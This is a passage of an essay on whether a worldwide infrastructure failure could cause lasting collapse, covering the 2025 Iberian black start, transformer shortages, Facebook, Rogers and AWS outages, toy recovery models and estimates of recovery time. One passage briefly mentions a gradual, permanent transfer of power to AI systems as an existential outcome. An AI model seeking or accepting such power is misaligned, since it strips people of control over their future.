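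A failure must be both wide and long to cause a civilizational collapse. A six-hour worldwide blackout would end before most buffers ran out. Puerto Rico's power failure lasted 11 months, and the society survived it with outside help. A long failure in one region could bring down that region's government, but it would not be civilization-scale, because that by definition requires affecting most of the world.

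The two criteria are much more useful together. The most dangerous failure would be wide enough to stop others from making repairs or sending supplies, and long enough to use up people's stocks of food, water and fuel. No fixed number of countries or days defines such a failure, because one that hit the main transformer factories and grain exporters could be worse than one covering a larger area, and a world with two years of stored food could survive a longer failure than today's world could.

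A failure of that kind would probably kill an enormous number of people, but it wouldn't have to be a collapse. Some governments might ration the remaining fuel, move people closer to food and use the first year to prepare for farming without machinery. North Korea's government survived its famine, though with food aid from countries that were working normally. A collapse could also outlast the blackout. Some scholars count only losses that last for a generation, but the blackout itself wouldn't have to last that long.

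Another weakness of duration as a test is that people can measure it only after the failure ends. A month into a worldwide blackout, they might know roughly how far it had spread and how much food was left. To judge whether the power would return before the food ran out, they would need to know whether anyone could restart the grids without power from a working one.

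## Loss of restart capacity: when repair depends on what has failed

Most power stations can't start without electricity. A coal or gas station needs it to run pumps, fans, valves and control computers before it can generate any of its own, and it normally takes that electricity from the grid. If the whole grid is down, operators have to begin with the few stations that can start without outside power and use their output to start the rest. Engineers call this a black start, and it is hard because restoring the grid takes electricity that the grid would normally supply.

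Restart capacity has five parts: energy, equipment, information, skills and coordination. Energy includes the electricity needed to start a power station and the diesel for a repair lorry. Equipment includes the large transformers that a grid can't run without. Information means knowing what is broken and the state of everything else. During the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators had too little information about small generators such as rooftop solar panels to be sure how much power a district would draw or produce once they reconnected it.

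Skills mattered most in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut off about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They still knew how to run the network without its computers, a skill that companies might lose as they hand more of the work to AI tools. Coordination was a weak point in Puerto Rico, where the power company was slow to ask mainland utilities for crews.

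A repair usually needs all five parts, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, a warehouse full of transformers is of little use to a repair crew with no fuel for its lorries.

Restart capacity has an advantage over duration as a criterion for collapse, because people can check much of it before anything fails. They can count spare parts, test generators and hold drills. But nobody had tried to restart the whole Spanish grid from nothing until 2025, and the attempt revealed problems that the plans had missed.

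### A black start, step by step

Operators first work out what has failed and open circuit breakers, which splits the dead grid into sections they can switch on separately. They then start a station that needs no outside power. This is often a hydroelectric plant, because a battery or a small diesel generator can supply enough power to open its gates and let falling water turn the turbine.

The station energizes a short stretch of line and begins to supply a few customers. Many generators run badly with almost no load, so the station needs some customers, but it can't take on too many at once. If demand rises above what the station is producing, the frequency of the current falls, and if it falls too far, the station disconnects to prevent damage and the operators have to start again. They therefore add customers and generators in small, matched steps, forming a power island, which is a small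 working grid within the blacked-out network.

When an island is steady enough, operators use it to start larger stations, such as gas plants. Finally, they join the islands. Two islands must have nearly the same voltage and frequency, with their currents rising and falling in step, before operators close the breaker between them. Otherwise, the surge can damage equipment or shut both islands down.

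Restarting a grid is much easier when a neighbour's grid is still working, because operators can close a line across the border and receive a steady voltage and frequency from the start. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a set of slides presented for the official investigation, shows that Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts afterwards, while Portugal had to begin with black starts at two of its own stations.

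Most times below come from a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), Europe's association of grid operators. The count of islands at 15:30 comes from the trade publication Power Peak Digest. All times are local to Spain.

| Time | Step in the restoration |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fail completely |
| 12:44 | A first line from France is live |
| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live |
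| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight power islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line from Spain reaches Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |

Restoration took about fifteen and a half hours in Spain and twelve in Portugal. Some customers waited longer, with the last reconnected after around 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). This was fast for a blackout of that size. Great Britain's restoration standard, due to apply from the end of 2026, requires the grid operator to be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

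France supplied the most outside power. RTE's *Foire aux questions* (2025), from the French grid operator, reports that exports to Spain rose from 500 to 1,500 megawatts between 13:00 and 18:00 and then to 2,000. Spain had been using roughly 25,000 megawatts before the blackout, so the first 500 megawatts were about 2 percent of normal demand. This power was useful mainly because engineers could use it to start other equipment.

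Morocco made 519 megawatts available, according to Middle East Online's *Morocco mobilised 38% of its production capacity*. The percentage in that headline can't refer to Morocco's total capacity, which is more than 10,000 megawatts. The German operator Amprion sent France electricity while France was supplying Spain, as Ghana News Agency's *Germany’s Amprion gave France electricity as France helped Iberia out* (2025) reported the next day. None of this would have been possible if the failure had spread north, and RTE credits automatic protections that cut the lines to Spain with preventing that.

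### What went wrong in the restart

ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026. According to the summary in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), many interacting factors combined to cause a fast rise in voltage. Power Magazine lists failed local restarts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, all of which had to take power from neighbouring zones. Some black-start units were hard to start, and some islands were unstable because operators couldn't control the renewable generation within them. Local distribution companies and power stations also lost voice communications, though the main grid operators kept theirs.

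The *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), by Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, describes the restoration of voltage from hydroelectric plants as rapid but difficult, with staff having to repeat steps many times. It attributes this to procedures written for a localized failure, in which the rest of the grid would still be running. The procedures therefore assumed some of the outside help that the blackout had removed.

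A slow restart can also be dangerous at nuclear stations, because a reactor that has shut down still produces heat and its cooling system needs power throughout the blackout. Spain's seven reactors relied on emergency diesel generators until outside power returned, which took between five and 15 hours depending on the site. At the Trillo plant, one generator failed to start and another took over. The nuclear regulator, CSN, concluded that the blackout never compromised safety. In a much longer blackout, the generators would need further deliveries of diesel.

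Portugal is the closest thing to a test of restarting without a neighbour's help. Its only land connections are with Spain, and the lack of Spanish help made the restart harder, according to the Portuguese grid operator REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025). Spain had its first outside power about ten minutes after the collapse, while Portugal's first successful black start came after three hours and 38 minutes. The two black-start stations then supplied the areas around them, followed by areas farther out, with priority for hospitals, security forces and transport (REN, 2025).

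A country can start its own grid with no power from abroad, which is some reason for optimism about a wider failure, but the evidence is limited. Portugal had outside power after about six hours, its equipment was undamaged, and its engineers had food and could drive to work as usual. Nobody knows how long Spain would have taken without power from France and Morocco. The islands that did form might eventually have restored power to the regions where local restarts had failed, or they might have kept tripping.

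A restart can also get harder the longer it takes. Substations need batteries or generators to operate their breakers and to communicate with the control room. EU rules require the substations that matter most for restoration to keep working for at least 24 hours without mains power. After that, engineers might have to send people to operate equipment they could have switched remotely on the first day. The panel wants grid operators and key power stations to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public phone networks. It also recommends realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years. These measures would help on the first day, when ordinary blackouts end, but it is less clear that they would help in the second week of a much longer one.

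### Parts that take years to replace

A black start depends on most of the grid still working when power returns. That was true in Spain, where generators disconnected before the high voltage could destroy them. If many large transformers had burned out, the engineers could not have delivered the electricity even if they had followed every step correctly.

Large transformers can weigh several hundred tonnes. Lead times for them are now longer than the 12 to 24 months that Moersdorf and colleagues reported in 2023. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (almost two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. The International Energy Agency reported the same year that buyers of large transformers could wait up to four years.

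These figures measure how long a new customer waits, mostly in a queue. In an emergency, governments could put damaged grids at the front of that queue, and utilities could share spares or move transformers from places that need them less. Engineers might also restore part of the supply through the surviving transformers. A blackout caused by the loss of a dozen transformers would therefore be unlikely to last two and a half years.

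None of these remedies works well if the damage is very widespread. Spares would be scarce relative to the number of failed sites, and every government would want its orders filled first. The factories need electricity, special steel, copper, skilled winders and heavy transport. The 128-week wait assumes a working factory. If the blackout reached the factories too, the wait would depend on how soon someone could restart them, which might itself require a transformer.

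### Repair tools that run on the broken network

A circular dependence exists when each of two systems needs the other to recover. It may go unnoticed for years because both are normally running. Two telecommunications failures show how it can delay a repair even when the original mistake is simple.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook's engineers later explained that a command sent during routine maintenance had disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company's address servers, which other computers use to find Facebook, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. They all did so, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

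The engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network either, because it had failed and their backup route was also down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate relied on the same address system. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict security made it slow to get in and to change anything. Staff then brought services back gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes and raised electricity use by tens of megawatts. Facebook had practised for the loss of a whole region but never for the loss of its entire backbone, much as Spain's procedures had not covered a total blackout.

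On 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile and internet services nationwide for about a day, cutting off more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, staff had removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core of the network, and the excess crashed the core routers. The system for managing the network ran through the same core. Rogers staff also used the company's own phones, so many of them couldn't call one another. An independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because they couldn't get at the error logs.

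When Rogers's network failed, its rivals Bell and Telus offered to help. Rogers said it couldn't move its customers to their networks because the failure had cut off access to the databases needed to do so, and that those networks couldn't have handled the extra traffic anyway. Help from other working networks isn't always enough, because some part of the failed system has to be working to receive it.

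Both companies got round their circular dependence by using something the failure hadn't affected. Facebook's engineers travelled by road, and Rogers sent its staff SIM cards from other mobile companies. This suggests testing any repair plan by listing everything it uses and checking whether each item would still work after the failure. The test is much harder for a whole society than for one company, because a plan for the grid may rely on phones, fuel deliveries and wages, each of which relies on the grid in several ways. In a worldwide failure, there might also be no unaffected outsiders to provide help.

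### Overload that outlasts its cause

Even with the right tools, fixing the original fault may not end the failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes computer systems that stay overloaded after the cause has gone. A trigger, such as a brief network fault, starts the overload, and a feedback loop sustains it.

Repeated requests are a common reason a system stays down after the original fault ends. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second and normally gets 280. A fault stops it for ten seconds, and programs that got no answer resend their requests. If each request arrives twice, the database gets 560 a second. Most requests time out, so the programs keep resending them, and the load stays at 560 after the fault is over. Before the fault, the system looked healthy and used its hardware efficiently. At a normal load of 140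 requests a second, it would have recovered by itself, because the doubled load of 280 would still be below 300.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to a large share of the world's online businesses, had a failure of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it, though it uses the older term "congestive collapse". At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on, became unreachable in the company's northern Virginia region. Two copies of a program that updates internet addresses had interfered with each other. A slow copy replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and a faster copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left the database with no address, and the automatic system couldn't repair it.

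By 2:25 a.m., engineers had restored the addresses by hand, but another system had been failing in the meantime. AWS tracks its physical servers through leases, which a management program renews every few minutes, and the renewals needed DynamoDB. By the time the database came back, so many leases had expired that the program's attempts to re-establish them timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

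AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting the overloaded machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. A backlog of network settings then slowed new servers until 10:36, and other services had problems until 2:20 in the afternoon.

The original fault lasted just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Only the three hours of stuck leases clearly match Bronson and colleagues' definition. Some of the remaining disruption came from ordinary backlogs, which shrink as people work through them. Customers' servers that were already running kept working throughout, which made the failure much less severe than it might have been.

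*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 failures like the AWS case at 11 organizations, and concluded that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were of this type. The cases come largely from public incident reports, so they can't show how common such failures are overall. Engineers usually end them by reducing the load, for instance by turning away some requests until the system catches up.

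Power companies do something similar after a long blackout. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that normally switch on at different times all switch on together, which can briefly push demand above its usual level, so operators reconnect one district at a time. It is harder to reduce the load on a hospital or a water system. AWS could refuse to start new servers for a few hours, but people in a blacked-out city still need as much water when the pumps can't keep up.

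### Models of failed recovery

Researchers have built mathematical models of systems that can get stuck in this way. In *Spontaneous recovery in dynamical networks*, Majdandzic, Podobnik and colleagues (2014) study a network whose parts, or nodes, can fail for internal reasons and recover after a fixed time. If internal failures hit each node at an average rate *p* and each lasts for a time *τ*, the share of nodes down for internal reasons settles at

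*p*\* = 1 − e^(−*pτ*).

A node also becomes likely to fail if too few of its neighbours are working. This second rule lets the same network, with the same failure rates, settle into either of two states, one with most nodes working and one with most of them down. Once most nodes are down, restoring the network requires lowering the failure rate below where it was just before the collapse. In a small network, a chance run of recoveries can also return the whole system to the working state.

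Danziger and Barabási (2022) apply a related idea to infrastructure in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*. Earlier models, including the one by Buldyrev and colleagues, assumed that a failed part in one network immediately breaks a part in another. Danziger and Barabási argue that there is little evidence for such direct damage, but good evidence that a network needs others for its repairs. In their model, the speed of repair in one network therefore depends on how well a supporting network is working at the time. They also collected recovery times for millions of power failures and used natural experiments to separate this effect from shortages of crews and materials.

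This is probably the more realistic account of how infrastructure systems depend on each other. Spain's undamaged backup generators ran short of fuel because lorries were stuck in traffic. But the data come from failures that people repaired, so they support the claim that recovery slows when other systems fail, but can't show that it ever stops.

A toy model shows how slowing down could turn into stopping. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let *x* be the share of infrastructure that is working, from 0 to 1, and suppose that it changes at the rate

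d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*) − 0.16*x*.

The last term represents breakdowns, which take out 16 percent of whatever is working per unit of time. The term before it represents repairs. It includes the factor (1 − *x*) because there is more to repair when more is broken, and *x*² because each repair needs two working services, such as power and communications. If each service works a share *x* of the time, independently of the other, both are available a share *x*² of the time.

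The system stops changing when repairs equal breakdowns. The equation can be rewritten as

d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(*x* − 0.2)(*x* − 0.8),

so this happens at 0, 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the system is stable, because a small loss makes repairs outpace breakdowns. It is stable at 0 as well, since nothing is left to make repairs with. The value 0.2 is the dividing line between the two. If a disaster leaves 25 percent of the infrastructure working, repairs exceed breakdowns (0.047 against 0.040) and the system climbs back to 80 percent. If it leaves 15 percent, breakdowns are ahead (0.024 against 0.019) and the system runs down to nothing.

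The trap depends on the assumption that repairs need more than one working service. If they needed only one, *x* would replace *x*², and the system would recover from any starting point above zero. The dividing line also depends on the breakdown rate. If the rate is 0.24 instead of 0.16, the working state falls to 60 percent and the dividing line rises to 40 percent, so a smaller disaster can trap a badly maintained system. Above a rate of 0.25, there is no working state.

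A small amount of outside help removes the trap in this model. Let *h* be repair capacity that doesn't depend on the failed system, so that *x*² becomes *x*² + *h*. Once *h* reaches about 0.008, the system recovers even from zero. In a healthy system, *x*² is 0.64, which is 80 times as large.

| Share working at the start | Outside help | What happens | Time to reach 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
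| 25 percent | None | Recovers | About 18 units |
| 15 percent | None | Runs down to zero | Never |
| 0 | 0.008 | Recovers | About 260 units |
| 0 | 0.02 | Recovers | About 30 units |

The last column shows that recovery time depends on how far help exceeds the threshold. With barely enough help, the system spends most of its recovery moving slowly past the level where slightly less help would have left it trapped. With two and a half times as much help, recovery is almost nine times as fast. The helpers could leave once more than a fifth of the infrastructure is working, because the rest would then recover without them.

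In the model, the most dangerous feature of a worldwide failure is that *h* might be close to zero. An island with every line down could recover if a working mainland sent crews, but a world that still had 15 percent of its infrastructure might not.

### What the equations leave out

The toy model's most important omission is improvisation. In the model, people can repair things only with working infrastructure or outside help. In practice, staff at the Madrid data centre drained fuel from their own cars, and Ukrainian crews went back to closing breakers by hand. Such efforts don't depend on the failed system, so they act like a small amount of *h* that comes from inside the disaster. Judging by the model, a small amount could be enough.

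People may not always be able to improvise repairs. Most recorded improvisation draws on things that a working society had recently supplied, such as full petrol tanks and passable roads. Fuel for one generator is also easier to improvise than a 300-tonne transformer.

The model also treats all infrastructure as equally useful, whereas engineers choose what to restart first. If the working 10 percent of a grid supplies the right power stations, phone exchanges and fuel depots, it can do far more than the equation predicts, which is the principle behind a black start. Equally, a working half of the grid could do less than predicted if none of it is near the factory that makes the missing part.

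Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It has no buffers, so it can't show repair crews running out of food or substation batteries going flat. Its breakdown rate is constant, although machines without maintenance would presumably fail more often each year. It also leaves out the possibility that people die, leave, forget how the equipment works or fight over what remains.

Because of these gaps, nobody can apply the 20 percent line, or any other number, to a real country. The useful result is that two failures of similar size can end very differently if one leaves slightly more repair capacity.

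Zero restart capacity is permanent in the model, which may be too pessimistic. The engineers who built the first power grids had no existing grid to draw on, but they had coal, workshops, horses and people who understood the machines. A society that had lost all its modern restart capacity might be able to follow a similar route, though it would take far longer than replacing a transformer.

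## Irreversibility: a slow recovery and no recovery

A society that had lost all its restart capacity might take decades or thousands of years to rebuild, or it might never recover. A recovery 3,000 years later would not help anyone alive at the time of the collapse, but it would matter enormously for humanity's long-term future. This is why a permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe and a very long one may not.

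### Why a missed date proves nothing

A performance curve that has stayed at zero for 500 years can't show whether recovery will begin a century later or never.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that if a society has not recovered by some date, analysts should report only that. To call the loss irreversible, they also need to explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. A low estimated chance of recovery isn't enough, because an estimate of 5 percent, for example, describes the experts' own uncertainty, and the society may still recover.

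Recovery is clearly impossible if humanity goes extinct. If people survive, proving that they could never recover would require identifying something that industrial life needs and people can't replace, then showing that no substitute would work for anyone at any later time. This is hard to establish in advance, and it is about as hard to establish that humanity would certainly recover.

A long delay can still become permanent if something kills everyone while they are rebuilding. If the risk of extinction were 1 percent per century, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving a 5,000-year recovery. At 0.1 percent per century, the chance would be about 95 percent. For natural hazards, the risk is probably closer to 0.1 percent or lower, because modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years. At 1 percent per century, the odds of surviving that long would have been about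 one in 500 million. There is no comparable record for engineered diseases or nuclear weapons.

### Catastrophe times non-recovery

The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of recovering from it are separate numbers, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* combines them in a short formula:

*x* = *p* × (1 − *Q*).

In this formula, *p* is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss if such a catastrophe happens, and *x* is the resulting existential risk. The paper applies the formula to catastrophes involving AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a solar storm.

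In a hypothetical case, a worldwide infrastructure collapse has a 2 percent chance of happening this century. If humanity would then have a 5 percent chance of never recovering, the existential risk is 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. If the chance of never recovering is 50 percent, the risk is one in 100. Two people who agree about the danger to power grids can therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of existential risk because they disagree about how likely humanity is to recover.

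The term 1 − *Q* includes failure to rebuild, extinction, and a future in which people rebuild everything but permanently lose control over where their civilization is going. The formula leaves out existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent transfer of power to AI systems, so their probability has to be added separately.

*Q* can rise even when total existential risk falls and humanity is no worse at recovering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world faces a 4 percent chance of a milder collapse, with a 1 percent chance of being permanent, and a 1 percent chance of a severe collapse, with a 20 percent chance of being permanent. The total existential risk is 0.24 percent, and *Q*, the average chance of permanent loss after a collapse, is just under 5 percent. If governments then prevented all the milder collapses, total risk would fall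 to 0.20 percent, but *Q* would rise to 20 percent because only the severe kind would remain.

The formula doesn't supply either number. For *Q*, people have to argue about survivors, knowledge, fuel and history.

### Survivors, and nobody outside

The first argument for recovery is that people live almost everywhere. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez (2020) considered a simultaneous breakdown of nearly all the world's critical systems lasting more than six months. Rodriguez thought extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but the buildings still stood and the climate stayed normal. Several billion people would at first live on food from shops and warehouses and on nearby fresh water, then hoard and fight over what was left. A smaller number would live on the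 remaining goods for one to ten years, which Rodriguez calls the grace period.

Moersdorf and colleagues put the world's food reserves at four to seven months, so a grace period of ten years is possible only if most people have died, leaving far fewer to share the food. A six-month reserve for eight billion people would last 800 million people five years, provided it didn't spoil and they could get to it.

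The philosopher William MacAskill considers a much worse case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A Happier World explains in a video summary of the chapter on collapse that if 99 percent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have today's tools, buildings and written knowledge, and some would probably be farmers, engineers or chemists. MacAskill concludes that humanity would probably recover, though it could take centuries. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the same question for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

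An infrastructure failure is one of the more hopeful cases for recovery, because a power cut doesn't itself burn libraries, poison soil or block sunlight. But some of its possible causes might do that kind of damage or hinder recovery in other ways. A nuclear war could destroy cities as well as grids, and survivors of a very deadly pandemic might be afraid to gather in the numbers that rebuilding requires.

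The main objection is that people could survive in many places without keeping working societies there. When the Classic Maya cities emptied, people in Europe and China didn't notice. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, argues that this kind of separation has ended. Even in the third century, when Rome, Parthia and Han China all went through severe crises, their economies were distinct enough that each crisis developed separately. Today's world has one system of trade, finance and production. Davies expects that if it collapsed, no region would keep advanced technology or be able to restore it elsewhere. He thinks such a collapse would be far worse than the ancient ones but is also less likely, because a richer and more inventive world can solve more of its problems.

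Davies is right about the integration, but some regions could fall less far than others. A collapse across most of the world could spare a few countries that grow their own food and run on hydroelectric power. They would lose imported computer chips and many medicines, and they might spend decades looking after themselves before they helped anyone else. But over several centuries, even one country that still had machine tools and engineering schools could greatly help the recovery. Whether any country would be in that position is an empirical question, and Davies doesn't examine individual countries.

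Survivors would also have to live with nuclear warheads, laboratory stocks of viruses and other dangerous materials left from before the collapse. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quoted in The Sociable, warns that a societal collapse and a drastic fall in population would make humanity less resilient. The researchers add that an engineered disease might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people to cause extinction if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors lived. That would be a deliberate attempt to exterminate humanity, and the researchers found extinction implausible without such an attempt in the three scenarios they studied (nuclear weapons, diseases and geoengineering).

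A partial collapse may carry a greater risk of nuclear war than a complete one, because a government that has lost its food supply but kept its missile crews can still start a war. If it also lost the crews, communications and maintenance staff, most of its warheads would probably stop working as designed within a few decades. This is partly because many modern designs use tritium, which has a half-life of about 12 years. The radioactive material in the warheads would stay dangerous for much longer.

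### Books, scrap metal and coal

Survivors would know that antibiotics, radio and electric motors are possible, and they could find examples to take apart, so they would not have to invent everything again. This is probably the biggest difference between rebuilding an industrial society and building the first one.

A surviving example doesn't always help, though. Builders in Europe largely lost the technique for making Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome still stood in Rome. Books would help more than ruins, but a book can't teach everything. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, just as recognizing a bicycle differs from being able to ride one. They discuss "recovery kits", collections of essential knowledge that people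 could assemble now for survivors. Later generations would have to find such a kit, read its language and work out what it was for. Most research on sending messages that far ahead has dealt with warning people away from buried toxic and nuclear waste.

Energy is the harder problem. Industrial countries have already used the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach, and they extract the rest with technology that uses a great deal of energy. Davies, following Harrison Brown, compares this to climbing a ladder and breaking each rung on the way up, so that nobody could climb it again after a fall. He concludes that civilization would almost certainly revive after a global collapse, but almost certainly not a technologically advanced one.

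"Almost certainly" is too strong. The argument is strongest for fuel, because burnt coal is gone. It is much weaker for metals, since survivors could melt down cars and girders, which contain far purer iron than any ore. Davies's own history of industrial growth begins with water power, from 1750 to 1820, before coal and steam replaced it. A society that understood electricity could still get much more power from rivers than an eighteenth-century mill owner could. People could also make charcoal from wood to smelt metal.

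It is harder to say whether this would be enough. Charcoal takes land that people might need for food, and the best rivers are often far from the ores and the farms. Water and wood might support a small industrial society with electric light, railways and some steel, but never eight billion people. MacAskill, who is more optimistic than Davies, also worries about coal. According to A Happier World, easily accessible coal is disappearing fast, and without it 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize. The video gives this as another reason to close coal power plants soon. The two sides partly agree on the mechanism. They disagree about how much accessible fuel is left and how well people could manage without it, and geologists and engineers could narrow that disagreement considerably.

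Even a successful recovery might not last. David Manheim's (2020) "fragile world hypothesis" is that technological societies may become more fragile as they grow more complex, so a rebuilt civilization might be heading for another collapse. Even if each recovery had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of seven successes in a row would be only 48 percent. Each new society would also start with less accessible fuel than the one before, unless it learned to do without.

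### What past recoveries can tell us

Optimists can point to a long record of recoveries. A Happier World describes the recovery of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings. Within days, a bank had reopened and some trains and water pumps were working. Within a decade, the population was back to its earlier level. Europe's population took much longer, about two centuries, to recover from the Black Death, and the city of Rome took some 1,400 years, until the 1930s, to pass its ancient peak.

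Hiroshima, medieval Europe and Rome all recovered, but none of them from a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima was in a country that still had railways, engineers and a government. Medieval Europe kept most of its institutions through the plague, so its history shows that a population can grow back but doesn't show that people can rebuild an organized society from nothing. Rome grew again after other parts of Europe had industrialized.

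In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) compared 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of population, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. They fitted a growth trend to each region and found 154 downturns, periods when the index fell significantly below the trend.

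To score each recovery, they compared three values of the index: *b* at the start of the downturn, *x* at its lowest point and *e* at its end. The formula is

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

A complete return to the starting level scores 1, and a population that stays at its lowest point scores 0. If the index fell from 100 to 40 and then climbed to 85, the score would be 0.6. The median in the study was 0.64, so a typical population had regained about 78 percent of its loss by the end of the downturn. As a side effect, the formula also gives a poor score to a population that ends well above its starting level, and some fast-growing populations in China, Korea and the Caribbean scored below zero.

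The median downturn lasted 98 years, but most downturns ended before the population had fully recovered. A downturn ends when the index is no longer significantly below the trend, and in 86 percent of cases the index was still lower at that point than at the start. Often another downturn began before recovery was complete. About 40 percent of downturns ended with the index at 90 percent or more of its earlier level.

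Regions with more frequent downturns had shallower ones and recovered better. Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure made populations more adaptable, though they note that several processes could be at work. This might be bad news for modern societies, few of which have had to rebuild after a collapse. But ancient herders who had learned to live with drought were very different from people who have never lived without electricity, so the finding might not apply to modern societies.

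The study is good evidence that human populations usually recover from regional disasters, often within a few generations. It is much weaker evidence about institutions or technology, since a region could regain its population without rebuilding its cities. The downturns were also regional, and radiocarbon dates can't easily distinguish children born to survivors from migrants from neighboring regions. Some of the recoveries may therefore have depended on people from outside the affected area, and Davies thinks the modern world no longer has an outside of that kind.

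### Five thousand years from scratch

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that rebuilding would take about 5,000 years if survivors lost even farming, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 years. The estimate adds up the lengths of three stages.

| Stage | Estimated time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years | Ancient population downturns, and the slow adoption of farming in the Near East |
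| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | About 2,500 years | The growth of social complexity in 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | About 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

Jehn calls this an educated guess and points out that no society has gone through all three stages in this way. The figures describe typical cases under good conditions.

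The first stage has the weakest support. Jehn bases it partly on the downturns that Riris and colleagues measured, using the time a population spent below its trend as a stand-in for the time people need to develop farming. Those are different things, and many of the populations were already farming. Jehn also writes that most of the declines took 100 to 500 years to recover from and that longer ones were rare. In the study, only 31 percent lasted 100 to 500 years, while about half were shorter than a century and 19 percent were longer than 500 years. The evidence from the Near East, where early attempts at farming took about 2,000 years to become established agriculture, is more relevant, but those farmers had to discover for themselves that wheat was worth planting.

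The starting point matters even more. By Jehn's figures, survivors who kept farming would need about 3,000 years to recover, and those who also kept a functioning pre-industrial state would need about 500. An infrastructure failure seems unlikely to make everyone forget how to farm, since hundreds of millions of people already farm with few industrial inputs. The 5,000-year figure therefore describes a much deeper collapse than the loss of electricity would normally be expected to cause.

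Borrowed knowledge could shorten the last stage too. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn doesn't expect survivors to have this advantage, because no industrial country would be left to learn from. But they would still have the books and wreckage of industrial countries, so they might take somewhere between China's 50 years and the original 500.

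The total also covers only how long recovery would take if it happened, not how likely it is. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society within a few thousand years is fairly likely but is unsure about recovery beyond that. States arose independently in several parts of the world, whereas industrialization began once, in Britain, and spread from there. That single case is very weak evidence about how often industrialization would happen, because Britain may have been lucky or may just have industrialized before anyone else had the chance.

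### A model in which civilization always comes back

Blanco and colleagues simulated collapse and recovery to study how much of the time a civilization is technologically active, partly to learn whether we should expect to detect civilizations on other planets. The simulation covers ten imagined futures for Earth, each lasting 1,000 years. In each one, a civilization uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate and collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some years, gets back a fixed fraction of its original resources, and starts again.

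The future called Ouroboros can be worked out by hand. The civilization begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. After 70 dormant years, it gets back 35 percent of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. It collapses again around year 900, lies dormant for another 70 years, and is then active for about 30 years before the simulation ends. In total, it is active about 86 percent of the time, close to the 87 percent that Blanco and colleagues report from 200 runs with slightly varied numbers.

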